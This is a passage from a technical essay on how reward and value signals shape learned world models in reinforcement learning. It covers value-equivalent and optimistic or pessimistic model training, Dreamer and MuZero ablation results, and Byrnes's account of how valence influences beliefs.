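This argument assumes that the loss measures the average value a model predicts. In practice, programs often compare single samples, and Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that this can introduce an error of its own. If the model draws one outcome at random and the loss compares its value with that of one real outcome, the average loss is, apart from a constant,

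$$(J-2)^2+\text{the variance of the values the model predicts}.$$

In the example, the true probabilities give a loss of 6 because the value of a dig varies. A model that always predicts finding nothing has a loss of 4, so training favours it, even though it values the dig at 0 instead of 2. If silver turned up 60% of the time, the true average would be 3, and a model that always predicted silver would have the lowest loss and value the dig at 5. This loss can therefore make a model flattering, but only by accident, because it favours whichever single outcome has a value closest to the true average.

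MuZero's model avoids the problem because it returns a single internal state rather than a random draw. That state can have a value of exactly 2, even though no dig produces anything worth 2. For models that do draw samples, Voelcker and colleagues estimate the variance from two or more draws and subtract it. But the corrected loss still isn't safe for training the value function. The model might sample silver when the real dig found nothing, and the loss would then pull the value estimates for silver and for nothing towards the same number. Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the value function on an ordinary loss instead.

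### How optimism gets into a model

An agent can become optimistic even if it starts with the correct probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) shows how this happens when an agent chooses actions by inference. The agent assumes that it succeeded at every step and infers which actions probably led there. Formally, it conditions on a success variable at each step, whose probability of indicating success is proportional to $e^{r}$.

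In a world without chance, this gives sensible plans. But if an action can have several outcomes, assuming success also changes their probabilities. By Bayes's rule,

$$p(s'|s,a,\text{success})\ \propto\ p(s'|s,a)\,e^{V(s')}.$$

For the digging example, the weight on silver is $0.4e^5\approx59.4$ and the weight on nothing is 0.6, so the agent reasons as if silver were 99% certain. Gold stays at zero, because no amount of value can make an impossible outcome possible. The estimated value of an action becomes

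$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\log\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,e^{V(s')},$$

which comes to about 4.1 for the dig. The agent would turn down a certain reward of 3 for a gamble that is really worth 2.

Levine describes the agent as behaving as if it could influence the environment as well as its own actions, with a penalty for each departure from the true probabilities. Such an agent would accept the penalty to remove unlikely disasters from its risky plans, but in reality the disasters would still happen. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this optimism an artefact of exact inference. The survey's version of the formula includes a temperature, which divides the values before the exponential and multiplies the logarithm afterwards. At a temperature of 10, the dig is worth about 2.3, so the optimism shrinks but doesn't disappear.

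The fix is to hold the transition probabilities at their true values and let only the policy change. The logarithm and the exponential then drop out of the calculation for the next state, and the dig is worth 2 again. Separate training does nearly the same thing for Dreamer. The designers of Dreamer 4 avoided the same mistake when they chose not to train video prediction only on successful recordings.

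Other researchers let the model change on purpose. They want to close the objective mismatch, the gap between the loss a model is trained on and the quality of the decisions made with it. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, give the model and the policy a single objective, the total of an adjusted reward along imagined paths:

$$r_{\text{adj}}=(1-\gamma)\log r(s,a)+\log\frac{p(s'|s,a)}{\tilde p(s'|s,a)}-(1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma).$$

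The middle term penalizes transitions that are more likely in the model than in reality, and the last term is a constant. The best model under this objective differs from the true one because it multiplies the real probability of each path by the path's total reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

In the digging example, that model predicts silver with near certainty. (Rewards must be positive here, so finding nothing is worth a very small amount instead of 0.) In a one-step version of the calculation, the silver contributes $\log 5$ and the penalty contributes $\log 0.4$. The total is $\log 2$, the logarithm of the dig's true value, so the penalty exactly cancels the optimism.

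The cancellation isn't always exact, but Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the objective is never higher than the logarithm of the true expected return. A policy that does well by this measure must therefore do at least as well in reality. An earlier method, VMBPO, left out the logarithm of the reward and so maximised an upper bound. In a three-state test, its agent chose a state with a slightly higher reward, but wind blew it out of that state half the time, so it earned less than it could have.

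The models trained this way are optimistic in practice. On a grid where random noise pushed the agent in every direction equally, the learned noise pushed it towards the goal. The agent solved the task faster than one that learned from the exact dynamics, probably because it reached the goal more often in imagination. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to move a puck, the puck in the model slid towards the arm before the arm touched it. The puck's true motion was deterministic, so in theory the model should not have been optimistic, but the network couldn't represent the motion perfectly, and training resolved the remaining uncertainty in the agent's favour.

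The guarantee depends on the penalty, which depends on the true probabilities. These are unknown, so a classifier estimates the penalty by learning to distinguish real transitions from imagined ones. In one test, the model had to make the same prediction for all nine squares in a block, so its predictions were wrong near walls. The penalty led the agent to avoid those areas and reach its goal, whereas without it the agent tried to walk through a wall.

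On the larger robot tasks, however, Eysenbach and colleagues removed the penalty from the policy's reward because it discouraged exploration. They still trained the model towards higher values, so the lower bound no longer applied. Even so, on a drawer-opening task the agent's value estimates were more accurate than those of another agent whose model was trained by likelihood. The other agent's very high estimates suggested model exploitation, in which a planner chooses actions whose predicted return is high because the model is wrong about them. Keeping the reward-maximising gradient out of a model evidently isn't enough to prevent inflated estimates.

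### Optimism for exploring, pessimism for fixed data

Likelihood training can also leave an agent too pessimistic. Suppose an agent has the correct model of lever A, which gives a reward of 1 half the time. Its model of lever B allows two possibilities, a reward of 1 either 30% or 80% of the time. The true rate is 80%, but B fails on the first three tries. Three failures in a row have a probability of 0.343 at the lower rate and 0.008 at the higher, so the agent settles on 30% and pulls A from then on. Its predictions about A are accurate, but it never gathers the evidence that would correct its estimate for B. If it had overestimated B instead, it would have kept pulling B and gathered that evidence.

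Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, connect this problem with the way agents like Dreamer separate learning a model from learning a policy. Their remedy dates from 1982, when P. R. Kumar and A. Becker proposed reward-biased maximum likelihood. After $t$ steps, the agent picks the model $\tilde p$ that maximises

$$\alpha(t)\,J^*(\tilde p)+\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\tilde p(s'_i|s_i,a_i),$$

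where $J^*(\tilde p)$ is the reward that the best policy would earn if the model were true. The weight $\alpha(t)$ must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that $t\,\alpha(t)$ keeps growing without limit. In the lever example, a weight of $1/\sqrt t$ satisfies both conditions. The three failures favour the gloomy model by $\log(0.343/0.008)\approx3.76$. Multiplied through by $t$, the bonus for the hopeful model is $0.3\sqrt t$, because its best policy earns 0.8 per pull instead of 0.5. The bonus overtakes the evidence at about the 157th pull, and the agent tries B again. If B really paid only 30% of the time, further failures would soon outweigh the bonus.

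Kumar and Becker proved that this method eventually finds the true model and an optimal policy, in the sense of a long-run average. Mete and colleagues adapt it to DreamerV3 by adding a loss to the world model:

$$L_{\text{opt}}=-\alpha\sum_t A_t\,\log p(z_{t+1}|h_{t+1}).$$

$A_t$ is positive when an imagined path turned out better than expected, so training makes the transitions on that path more likely. Another term keeps the predictions from becoming too certain. The formula is Dreamer's policy loss with the model's prediction in place of the action. The designers deliberately send a reward-maximising gradient into the world model, which separate training does not allow.

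The weight $\alpha$ is only 0.0001, and in a test on a pole-balancing task with sparse rewards, a weight of 0.1 badly damaged learning. Because the weight stays constant instead of shrinking, the 1982 theorem doesn't cover this agent. On 26 Atari games with about two hours of play each, its average score was 153% of human level, against 97% for DreamerV3. This overstates the benefit, because two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for about 54 of the 55 percentage points gained. Average scores rose in 14 games and fell in 11. In Krull the median score fell, so a few very good runs must have produced the gain.

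Optimism can help an agent like this because it acts on the inflated predictions, and the results correct the model. An agent that learns only from a fixed set of recordings can't correct its model this way. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that training a model on fixed data to raise imagined returns can pull it away from the true dynamics and mislead the policy.

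Designers of such agents therefore often turn the gradient around. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, train a model to lower the policy's predicted value while still fitting the recordings:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\tilde p}\ \Big\{\lambda\,V^\pi_{\tilde p}-\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[\log\tilde p(s'|s,a)\big]\Big\}.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pessimism. If the recordings include many digs at a spot, the likelihood term keeps the model near the true 0.6 and 0.4. At a spot where nobody has dug, no data limit the pessimism, so the model can predict that every dig fails. The policy then gains little in the model by going there. In theory, a policy's value in the worst model that fits the data is, with high probability, no higher than its true value.

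RAMBO's training only approximates that worst case, and its pessimism is hard to control because a gradient that simply pushes value down, like one that pushes it up, has no natural stopping point. The designers set $\lambda$ to 0.0003 and reported that the adversarial training was crucial to their results. In *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) varied $\lambda$ on recordings of a simulated running robot. Values from 0 to 0.005 made no clear difference to the agent's value estimates, but at 0.05 and 0.1 the estimates fell towards extremely negative numbers.

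ROMI, a method from Qiao and colleagues, restores the comparison with a target. The target is the lowest value among states within a distance $\xi$ of the recorded next state. If the recorded state is worth 5 and the worst nearby state is worth 3, the target is 3. The loss is the squared difference between the target and the expected value that the model predicts. The target is deliberately too low, and $\xi$ controls by how much.

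A model trained only on this loss could get the value right but the state badly wrong, and its errors would then grow over several imagined steps. ROMI therefore trains the model on likelihood and uses a second network to weight each recorded transition. That network learns weights that reduce the pessimistic value loss, and no value gradient acts on the model directly.

This arrangement resembles Byrnes's compromise, in which goals affect only how much an agent learns from an event, but ROMI uses the weights to make a model pessimistic. Suppose ten recorded digs found nothing six times and silver four times. If each failure counts double, likelihood training gives silver a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.4, and the predicted value falls from 2 to 1.25. Counting each success double instead would make the model too optimistic. Weights that depend on how good an outcome was can therefore bias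 a model even if it learns only from real events.

Chen and colleagues address a different weakness of RAMBO, which updates the policy and the model in turn, treating each as a fixed part of the other's environment. Their method, ROMBRL, accounts for how the worst-case model would respond to each policy update. It also automatically adjusts its equivalent of $\lambda$ to keep the model within a set distance of the likelihood-trained one. ROMBRL had the best results in their comparison when they added random noise to the environment, and it performed about as well as the leading methods without noise.

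### When the model helps to produce its own targets

The value-equivalent loss in the digging example had the correct target, 2. Real agents have to estimate the correct value, partly with the model they are training. In Atari games, part of MuZero's target is a value estimated by searching inside the model. With a discount of 0.997 and ten real rewards before the estimate, an estimate that is too high by 10 makes the target too high by 9.7. Even if each round of training matched its targets perfectly, the error would take about 23 rounds to halve.

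Without real rewards, an error might never shrink. Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, studied agents that also train their models and value estimates to agree with each other on imagined experience. Consider a single state that the agent never leaves, with a discount of 0.9 and a true reward of 1 per move, so that its value is 10. The model and the value estimate agree whenever

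$$\tilde v=\tilde r+0.9\,\tilde v.$$

A reward of 1 and a value of 10 satisfy this, but so do 0 and 0, or 2 and 20. Agreement can't distinguish the accurate pair from the ones that are too low or too high, so the agents keep a loss based on real experience alongside the new one.

It also matters which quantities the loss can change. Farquhar and colleagues tested three versions of the loss on small, randomly generated environments. One held the value estimate for the current state fixed and changed the model's reward and next state to fit it. If the estimate was 20, this would pull the predicted reward from 1 towards 2, so the agent would change its model of the world to match its expectations. That version was harmful, and letting everything change at once was ineffective. The version that worked put a stop-gradient around the predicted reward and the value of the next state, and adjusted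 only the current estimate and the imagined transitions that led to it. It learned values faster than Dyna, which changes only the value estimate.

Choosing the best action can bias predictions upward, even though none of these losses directly rewards high predictions. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate is 1 with probability 3/4 and −1 with probability 1/4, so it averages 0.5. If the agent uses the higher estimate as its next training target, that target will be too high on average.

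*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes how such an error can sustain itself. Deep Q-learning has no world model. A network estimates the value of each action in each state, and its target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Because neighbouring states look alike, raising an action's value in one state also raises it in the next. A reward can therefore make the same action look best there too, and the estimate feeds its own target:

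$$Q\leftarrow r+\gamma Q.$$

With a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.99, repeated updates on that one transition push the estimate towards 100, even if the agent can earn the reward only once. In the Atari game Alien, the best next action in the targets was the previous action far more often than it was any other action, as this explanation predicts.

The experiment concerns values, not predictions about the world, so it doesn't show that MuZero's model becomes flattering. But a value-equivalent model trained on inflated targets would have to inflate its predictions to match them. Unlike with a reward-maximising loss, the agent can still discover the error, because it will tend to choose the overvalued action and collect lower real rewards than predicted. An agent that never acts in the real environment can't discover the error this way, and any agent is less likely to discover it in states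 it seldom visits.

### Valence as sense data

In people, reward may shape beliefs in a way that is harder to classify as flattering or incomplete. Byrnes's *Valence & Beliefs* uses "valence" for the brain's signal of how good or bad a thought seems. This signal helps determine which thoughts and plans the brain pursues. Byrnes argues that it also reaches the brain's world model as a kind of sense data, along with hunger, pain and the position of the limbs. The world model learns to predict valence by correcting its errors, just as it learns to predict what the eyes will see.

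The gradient described so far comes from predicting reward. It doesn't teach people that an empty wallet is full of cash, however welcome the cash would be, because looking inside produces an error that corrects the belief, a protection Ned's brain lacked.

Valence can still affect which things a person groups together. Byrnes thinks of concepts as clusters of similar things, with valence as one of the dimensions of similarity. If a person likes one close-knit group and dislikes another that is otherwise identical, with equally strict beliefs, valence sets the two far apart, and the person may call only the disliked one a cult. Similarly, someone who likes religion but dislikes Scientology may say that Scientology isn't really a religion. Some concepts depend on valence much less; for example, people like some birds more than others but still count them all as birds.

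This isn't wishful thinking, since the person doesn't believe things because they would be welcome. Byrnes also thinks the design makes sense, because brains model the world in order to make decisions, and valence tracks what matters for those decisions. Supporters of value-equivalent models make the same argument.

Such a concept causes trouble when people use it to answer a factual question. "Talented" has a positive valence, so it's hard to judge a dancer's skill without being influenced by whether one likes the dancer. Psychologists call this the halo effect. It makes liked things look better and disliked things look worse, so it isn't quite flattery. It can also add a false belief about the dancer, so it does more than leave things out.

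Byrnes argues that the effect is often reasonable. A company that makes excellent mufflers, for example, probably makes good tyres. Similarly, if murderers tended to wear purple shirts, people would come to dislike purple shirts, and would be right to think that someone wearing one was more likely than others to be a murderer. But that argument works only if people count the evidence once. If someone dislikes a man because of his shirt, that dislike is not a further reason to suspect him.

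The evidence for the halo effect is also hard to interpret. In a 2000 study, Melissa Finucane and colleagues found that people tended to rate technologies such as nuclear power as either low-risk and high-benefit or the reverse, especially under time pressure. They concluded that people were relying on a general feeling about each technology. Byrnes suggests that some participants may have understood "beneficial" to mean "good overall", in which case their answers reflect a misunderstanding rather than a distorted belief.

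He expects future AI systems to show the halo effect to some extent, because he doubts that anyone can build a capable system in which desires never affect beliefs. He also expects a sufficiently intelligent system to notice that accurate beliefs are useful and to develop habits that correct for the effect, as some people do.

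## What experiments show about performance and about new goals

Keeping reward out of a world model is easier to recommend if it reduces performance only slightly. Researchers have measured the reduction by blocking one training signal at a time. It is small on Atari games, but on some other tasks agents do better when reward has more influence on the model. Much of the difference between these results comes from how much of what the agent sees matters for its task.

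### Blocking images or reward

In a direct test, DreamerV2's designers placed a stop-gradient between the model's internal state and either the decoder or the reward head. Each version of the agent played 55 Atari games for 200 million frames. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* summarises the scores in four ways.

| Average over 55 games | Full agent | Reward gradient blocked | Image gradient blocked |
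|---|---|---|---|
| Median, where a professional gamer scores 1 | 1.64 | 1.68 | 0.04 |
| Mean on the same scale | 11.33 | 6.18 | 0.31 |
| Mean, where the human world record is 1 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Mean on the record scale, with each game capped at 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

Without the image gradient, the agent did worse in 51 games and better in 3. Without the reward gradient, it did worse in 22, better in 15 and about the same in 18.

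The exception is the mean on the gamer scale, which falls by almost half, from 11.33, when reward is blocked. This mean is unreliable because the gamer did badly at a few games, such as Video Pinball, where a good agent can score many times the human result and dominate the average. Removing layer normalisation, a technical feature unrelated to reward, cut the same mean to 5.95 but barely changed the other three averages. The 11.33 might also be a mistake, because the paper gives exactly the same mean for a later version of the agent whose other three averages are all different.

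On Atari, a model can learn nearly everything the agent needs from images alone. The experiment gives little support to the designers' suggestion that such a model may also generalise better to new situations. They base this on some scores that improved when they blocked reward, but more scores got worse, and the goal stayed the same in every game.

A model can learn from reward without reconstructing images, even though DreamerV2's performance collapsed without them. DreamerV2's world model received no gradient from value estimates, so without images it had only rewards, episode endings and the KL terms to learn from. MuZero also learns from values and search results, and it plays Atari very well without reconstructing anything. However, it used far more resources. According to the DreamerV2 paper, MuZero used 20 billion frames and the equivalent of 80 days on one accelerator chip, against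 200 million frames and 10 days for DreamerV2. A later version, MuZero Reanalyze, used only 200 million frames but still took the equivalent of 80 days.

Hafner and colleagues repeated the test with DreamerV3 on 14 tasks from several domains, this time blocking the gradients from both reward and value. The agent again depended mostly on reconstruction. DreamerV3 also beat MuZero on the standard set of 57 Atari games with a fraction of the computation. That result is weaker evidence about the choice of loss, because the two agents also differ in their networks and in whether they search before acting.

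EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero that adds a loss for learning better encodings, achieved the best Atari results when play was limited to two hours per game. Hafner and colleagues point out that it also restarts levels early to get more varied data, which makes comparison with other methods difficult.

### Models that are too small

The argument for value equivalence is strongest when a model can't represent everything. Grimm and colleagues (2020) tested this argument on three small tasks. In "four rooms", an agent walks through a grid of 68 squares to a rewarded corner. In "catch", it moves a paddle under a falling ball, and in "cart-pole", it balances a pole on a moving cart. For each task, they collected data by choosing actions at random. They then trained one model to maximize likelihood and another to minimize a value-equivalence loss, computed a policy from each, and tried both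 policies in the real environment.

In the two grid tasks, each model had to build all its predictions from a single set of $k$ patterns, which limited its size. When $k$ is small, states that lead to different places have to share predictions. The value-equivalent models produced better policies than the predictive models in every comparison, and the difference was largest when the models were most restricted.

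Some of these comparisons gave value equivalence an advantage, because the loss used the true value functions of randomly generated policies, which a real agent would have to estimate. The others are better evidence, because the loss used only functions that the agent could construct without knowing anything about the environment. For catch, these were the features from which the agent computed its value estimates, and for cart-pole they were random neural networks. The value-equivalent models still did much better in these comparisons.

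In 2021, Grimm and colleagues tested whether a looser requirement helps small models. In a four-room grid with 104 states, they trained some models to give the right values for deterministic policies, and others for policies that sometimes act at random. As they reduced $k$, the models trained on deterministic policies led to better plans than the others, as the theory predicts, because more models can satisfy the deterministic requirement.

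They also measured the effect of training MuZero on its past policies, which they had proposed to address its limitation to a single policy. They saved its policy and value estimate every 50 updates and kept up to 128 of these earlier versions. Because the current policy had collected the rewards, they applied a standard correction to estimate what each earlier policy would have earned.

After 500 million frames, the extra loss had raised the average score in 32 of the 57 Atari games and lowered it in 21, with 4 ties. Some scores changed a lot, with Seaquest rising from about 28,000 to 142,000 and Robotank falling from 53 to 25. A statistical test across games gave a p-value of 0.044, so a difference this consistent would be fairly unlikely if the loss had no effect. With only three runs per game, the result is modest evidence that covering more policies helps. The loss may also have helped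 by giving the encoder more to learn from, rather than by making the model better for planning.

### Replacing the pixels

If value estimates can replace images as a training signal, a Dreamer agent should be able to learn without reconstructing them. MuDreamer, a version of DreamerV3, tests this by blocking the decoder's gradient and adding two predictions to those of reward and episode endings. One is the value of the current state, with a target based on observed rewards and a slowly changing copy of the value estimate. The other is the action that led to the current observation. Predicting the action doesn't involve reward, but the model has to represent what moved to work out which way a robot pushed.

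*MuDreamer* compares the agents after a million steps on 20 simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, each with a maximum score of 1,000. MuDreamer averaged 784.7, against a published 739.6 for DreamerV3. Most of the gain came from two tasks involving a four-legged robot, which account for 39 of the 45 points. Overall, MuDreamer did better on 10 tasks and worse on 9, with one tie. DreamerV3 did better on some tasks with rare rewards, including one where a cart must swing up a pole.

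The researchers also removed the new predictions to see which mattered.

| Version of MuDreamer | Mean score on 20 tasks |
|---|---|
| Complete | 784.7 |
| Without action prediction | 648.0 |
| Without value prediction | 628.8 |
| Without either | 505.4 |

Action prediction improved performance almost as much as value prediction, so MuDreamer's results don't show that reward-related signals are enough by themselves. Even with neither, MuDreamer did far better than DreamerV2 without images. Most of these control tasks give the agent frequent rewards, which probably explains part of the difference. MuDreamer also uses batch normalisation, which rescales quantities across a batch of examples and helps prevent the encodings from collapsing.

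The difference was much larger when the researchers replaced the plain backgrounds with videos of driving cars. They used different videos for training and testing, so an agent couldn't do well by memorising them. DreamerV3's average fell to 83.6, not far above the 47.9 of an agent acting at random, while MuDreamer averaged 517.0. In a task where the agent has to catch a small ball in a cup, DreamerV3 scored 957.1 with a plain background but 27.9 with the videos, while MuDreamer scored 904.5 with the videos.

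Reconstructed images suggest why. DreamerV3 learned to reproduce the background but often left out the robot's body. For MuDreamer, the researchers trained a decoder that couldn't affect the agent, and its images showed the body clearly against a blurred or single-coloured background. The moving video covers most of the image, so reproducing the cars reduces the reconstruction loss much more than reproducing the robot does.

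The opposite happened on Crafter, the small Minecraft-like game on which Hauri and Zenke tested Dreamer-CDP. Its score gives extra weight to achievements that the agent rarely reaches. If $s_i$ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent reaches achievement $i$, and there are $N$ achievements, the score is

$$\exp\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln(1+s_i)\right)-1.$$

Raising one success rate from 0% to 1% adds 0.69 to the sum, whereas raising another from 90% to 100% adds only 0.10.

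| Agent on Crafter | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2% |
| DreamerV3 | 14.5% |
| Dreamer-CDP, reward gradient blocked | 12.7% |
| MuDreamer | 7.3% |
| Dreamer-CDP without its loss for predicting encodings | 3.2% |

Dreamer-CDP's lead over DreamerV3 is within the variation between runs, and DreamerV3 collected more total reward, 11.7 against 9.8. The two agents are about equal, but they discovered and repeated achievements in different proportions. MuDreamer was clearly worse than both. Hauri and Zenke attribute this to Crafter's weak action signal, since many actions hardly change what the agent sees. Rewards are also sparse, so neither actions nor rewards gave MuDreamer much to learn from. Dreamer-CDP had a prediction target at every step, even without a reward, and it lost only 3.5 points when reward stopped shaping its encodings.

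A predictive loss therefore seems safer when rewards are rare and most of the image is relevant. But when irrelevant motion fills the image, predicting it can use up the model's capacity, and a signal about the task helps.

### When a more accurate model makes worse decisions

A predictive model can fail even without a distracting background. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained many models of simulated control tasks and compared each model's likelihood with the reward a planner earned using it. A higher likelihood often did not mean a higher reward. They then searched for small changes to a trained cart-pole model that would make its planner fail, and found some that sharply cut the reward but barely changed the likelihood.

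A model with higher likelihood can still lead to worse plans, partly because likelihood averages over the recorded data, while a planner relies on the model in particular places. Suppose a robot spends 99% of its recorded time on open floor and 1% beside a ledge. One model is off by 0.1 metres everywhere, so its average squared error is 0.01. Another is perfect on the floor but off by 0.5 metres at the ledge, so its average is 0.0025. The second model is more accurate by this measure, but a robot using it is more likely to fall.

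An August 2026 study examined world models written as computer programs, called code world models. One program got every tested prediction right, yet planning with it earned almost none of the achievable return. This can happen when the tests leave out the few transitions on which success depends. For example, a program could correctly predict every step of a walk through a building but omit the rule that a key opens the last door.

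Objective mismatch can also arise from how the agent uses a model rather than from which facts the model gets right. *PWM* (2025), by Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues, trains policies using the slope of the predicted return, which is how much the return changes when an action changes slightly. This method needs useful slopes as well as accurate predictions. Suppose a robot throws a ball at a wall. Throwing slightly harder makes no difference until the ball clears the top and lands far away. An exact model has a slope of zero almost everywhere below that point, so the robot gets no signal to throw harder. A model that smooths out this sudden change predicts the wrong landing point for many throws, but its slope points in the right direction.

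PWM reports that smoother world models can give better policies even when they are less accurate. Its agent outperformed methods that used gradients from the true dynamics, on tasks with up to 152 action dimensions. This is a reason not to judge a model by accuracy alone, but it doesn't support training the model to maximise reward. PWM can train its world model first, on recorded data, and then use the model's gradients to improve only the policy.

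### Using reward to decide what to predict

Several designs try to get the benefits of both losses by keeping a predictive target but letting reward or value determine which errors matter most. Lambert and colleagues tried a simple version that gave more weight to data close to a good path through the task.

*Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, mentioned earlier for its doubts about value-aware losses, proposes a finer weighting called VaGraM. If the model predicts the next state as $\tilde s'$ and the agent observes $s'$, its loss is proportional to

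$$\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial s'_i}\right)^2\left(\tilde s'_i-s'_i\right)^2,$$

where $i$ runs over the numbers that describe the state. The slope of the value function sets the weight of each error. For the robot with the gripper, suppose value changes by 3 per centimetre across the fingers and by 0.1 per centimetre along them. A one-centimetre error then costs 9 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second.

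A purely value-aware loss can let the predicted state drift far from any state the agent has seen, especially early in training, when the value estimate is poor. VaGraM's loss pulls the prediction towards the observed state. On a simulated hopping robot, VaGraM performed better than likelihood training when the researchers shrank the model or added irrelevant quantities to the state. With a large enough model and no irrelevant quantities, the advantage was usually small, which is consistent with Farahmand's argument.

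VaGraM resembles Byrnes's idea that goals should affect how much an agent learns from an event. Its weights depend on how steeply value changes, not on whether the outcome was good, so they don't favour good outcomes as counting successes twice would. They could still introduce a bias by accident. If an action has two possible outcomes and value changes much more steeply around the better one, the model's single prediction will move towards it.

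*HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the weights on the image and reward losses during training so that neither overwhelms the other. Adding this method to an existing Dreamer agent raised success rates on robot tasks with camera images by 10 to 69 percentage points.

In DreamerV2, by contrast, blocking reward made little difference. But DreamerV2 predicts 4,096 pixels for each reward, so the reward signal had little influence to begin with, and the experiment doesn't show what a stronger one would have done. The tasks also differ. Most of what moves in an Atari game tends to matter to the player, whereas a robot may need to track one small object on a large table. Even in Atari, DreamerV2 did worse than its rivals at Video Pinball, and its designers suspect this is because the ball is a single pixel.

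In *Policy-Shaped Prediction*, Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024) take the weights from the policy instead. They calculate how much a small change in each pixel would change the agent's choice of action, then average this over whole objects, which they identify with an image segmentation program. The objects that affect the choice most get more weight in the reconstruction loss. The method targets distractions that a model can learn to predict perfectly, which are especially harmful because devoting capacity to them keeps improving the model's predictions. It made the agent much more robust to such distractions.

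Letting the current policy determine what the model learns is risky. If the policy doesn't respond to an object because it hasn't yet learned what the object is for, the object gets little or no weight in the model's training, and the policy may then never learn its use. Keeping some weight on everything reduces this risk. The policy's slopes serve only as weights, so the gradient that reaches the model still comes from reconstruction errors, not from maximising reward.

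Predicting future states can also improve value estimates. GigaBrain-0.5M\*, a 2026 model for controlling robots, predicted value more accurately when it also predicted future states than when it predicted value alone. One plausible explanation is that two scenes can have the same value for different reasons, and predicting what comes next forces the model to distinguish them. A planner can ignore such distinctions once it has the correct values, as supporters of value equivalence point out, but learning those values may be easier for a model that keeps them.

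### New policies and new goals

In all these experiments, the agent pursued the same goal in training and testing. Value equivalence is riskier when the goal changes, as it did when the prices of silver and gold swapped in the digging example.

A change of policy is a milder test, since the rewards stay the same. In experiments on cart-pole, a simulated lunar lander and the Atari game Breakout, He and colleagues found that MuZero's value predictions get worse for unfamiliar policies. They also found that the model's errors limited how far planning could improve on the agent's existing policy.

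This is consistent with the small improvement that Grimm and colleagues got from training on past policies. Each past policy added conditions the model had to meet, but all the policies came from the same agent learning the same game. A new goal could require a policy unlike any of them.

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) added self-supervised losses to MuZero, which train the model to predict or reconstruct what the agent sees without using reward. They first tested this on Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels automatically. Each game's goal stays the same across levels, but the layout and appearance change. With the additional losses and enough different training levels, MuZero did much better on levels it had never seen.

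The benefits were less consistent in Meta-World, where a robot arm performs tasks such as opening a drawer or pushing an object, particularly when the agent had to learn new kinds of task rather than the same task with objects in new places. Self-supervised losses help a model retain information that its old rewards didn't require, which makes transfer possible but doesn't guarantee it. The agent still needs a new reward predictor, value estimates and policy, and its old experience may not include the movements that the new task requires.

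In *General Agents Need World Models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent succeeds at many goals, anyone who can observe its choices can use them to recover an approximate model of its environment, even if nobody trained the agent to predict anything.

The method offers the agent goals that amount to bets. For the button that opens a door with probability 0.9, the agent's first move must commit it to one of two outcomes over ten presses, either more than $k$ openings or at most $k$. It succeeds if that outcome occurs. If $k$ is 8, a competent agent commits to "more", which has a 74% chance of success. If $k$ is 9, "more" requires the door to open all ten times, which has only a 35% chance, so the agent commits to "at most". This switch shows that the agent treats the probability as being about 0.9.

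With more presses, the switch gives a more precise estimate. The proof therefore shows that the recovered model must become more accurate as the agent masters longer sequences of goals and fails at them less often. The paper also shows that no such guarantee is possible for an agent that handles only immediate goals. Such an agent may know which action is best now without having a definite view of how likely the outcomes are.

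This theorem limits how much of its environment a general agent can ignore. A model for one game can get the background wrong, but an agent has to represent the background correctly if it can be given goals about it. Adding tests narrows the set of value-equivalent models in the same way, but the result from Richens and colleagues also applies to agents with no separate world model.

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that the agent does well on a very wide range of goals. These are strong conditions, and a robot with a camera meets none of them exactly. The theorem also concerns the agent's success in the real environment, not the success it predicts for itself. An agent trained entirely by a reward-maximising gradient would have to act on accurate probabilities if it actually achieved all those goals, but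 not if it only predicted that it would.

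## How reward can shape beliefs when no gradient carries it

A stop-gradient restricts how training updates a world model, but reward still affects what the agent looks at, how hard a planner searches the model for high payoffs, and which trained models a developer keeps. Reward can also shape the model's beliefs in other ways if the model's forecasts can change events, or if the agent can change its own inputs.

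### Choosing what to see

People can't make themselves believe that an empty wallet is full, because looking inside corrects the belief. But in *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes points out that reward can still shape beliefs indirectly. Prediction errors train a person's beliefs, while reward trains their decisions, including what to read, whom to talk to and what to pay attention to. In his example, someone who wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent can search for news about violent socialists, read the top 50 stories and avoid thinking about what they are doing. They then come to believe it sincerely by learning from those stories.

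Suppose that 5% of news stories about some group involve violence, and that a reader is 19 times as likely to open one of these as any other story. Half of the stories they read will then involve violence. If they learn by predicting the next story they read, they will come to expect violence with a probability of 50%. That is accurate for the stories they read, but it is ten times the rate in the news as a whole.

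A world model that takes the agent's action as an input is partly protected. It can learn that searching for violent stories turns up violent stories, which is true and implies nothing about the group. But this works only if the model keeps track of how the agent found each story, and the agent still learns little about anything it never looks at.

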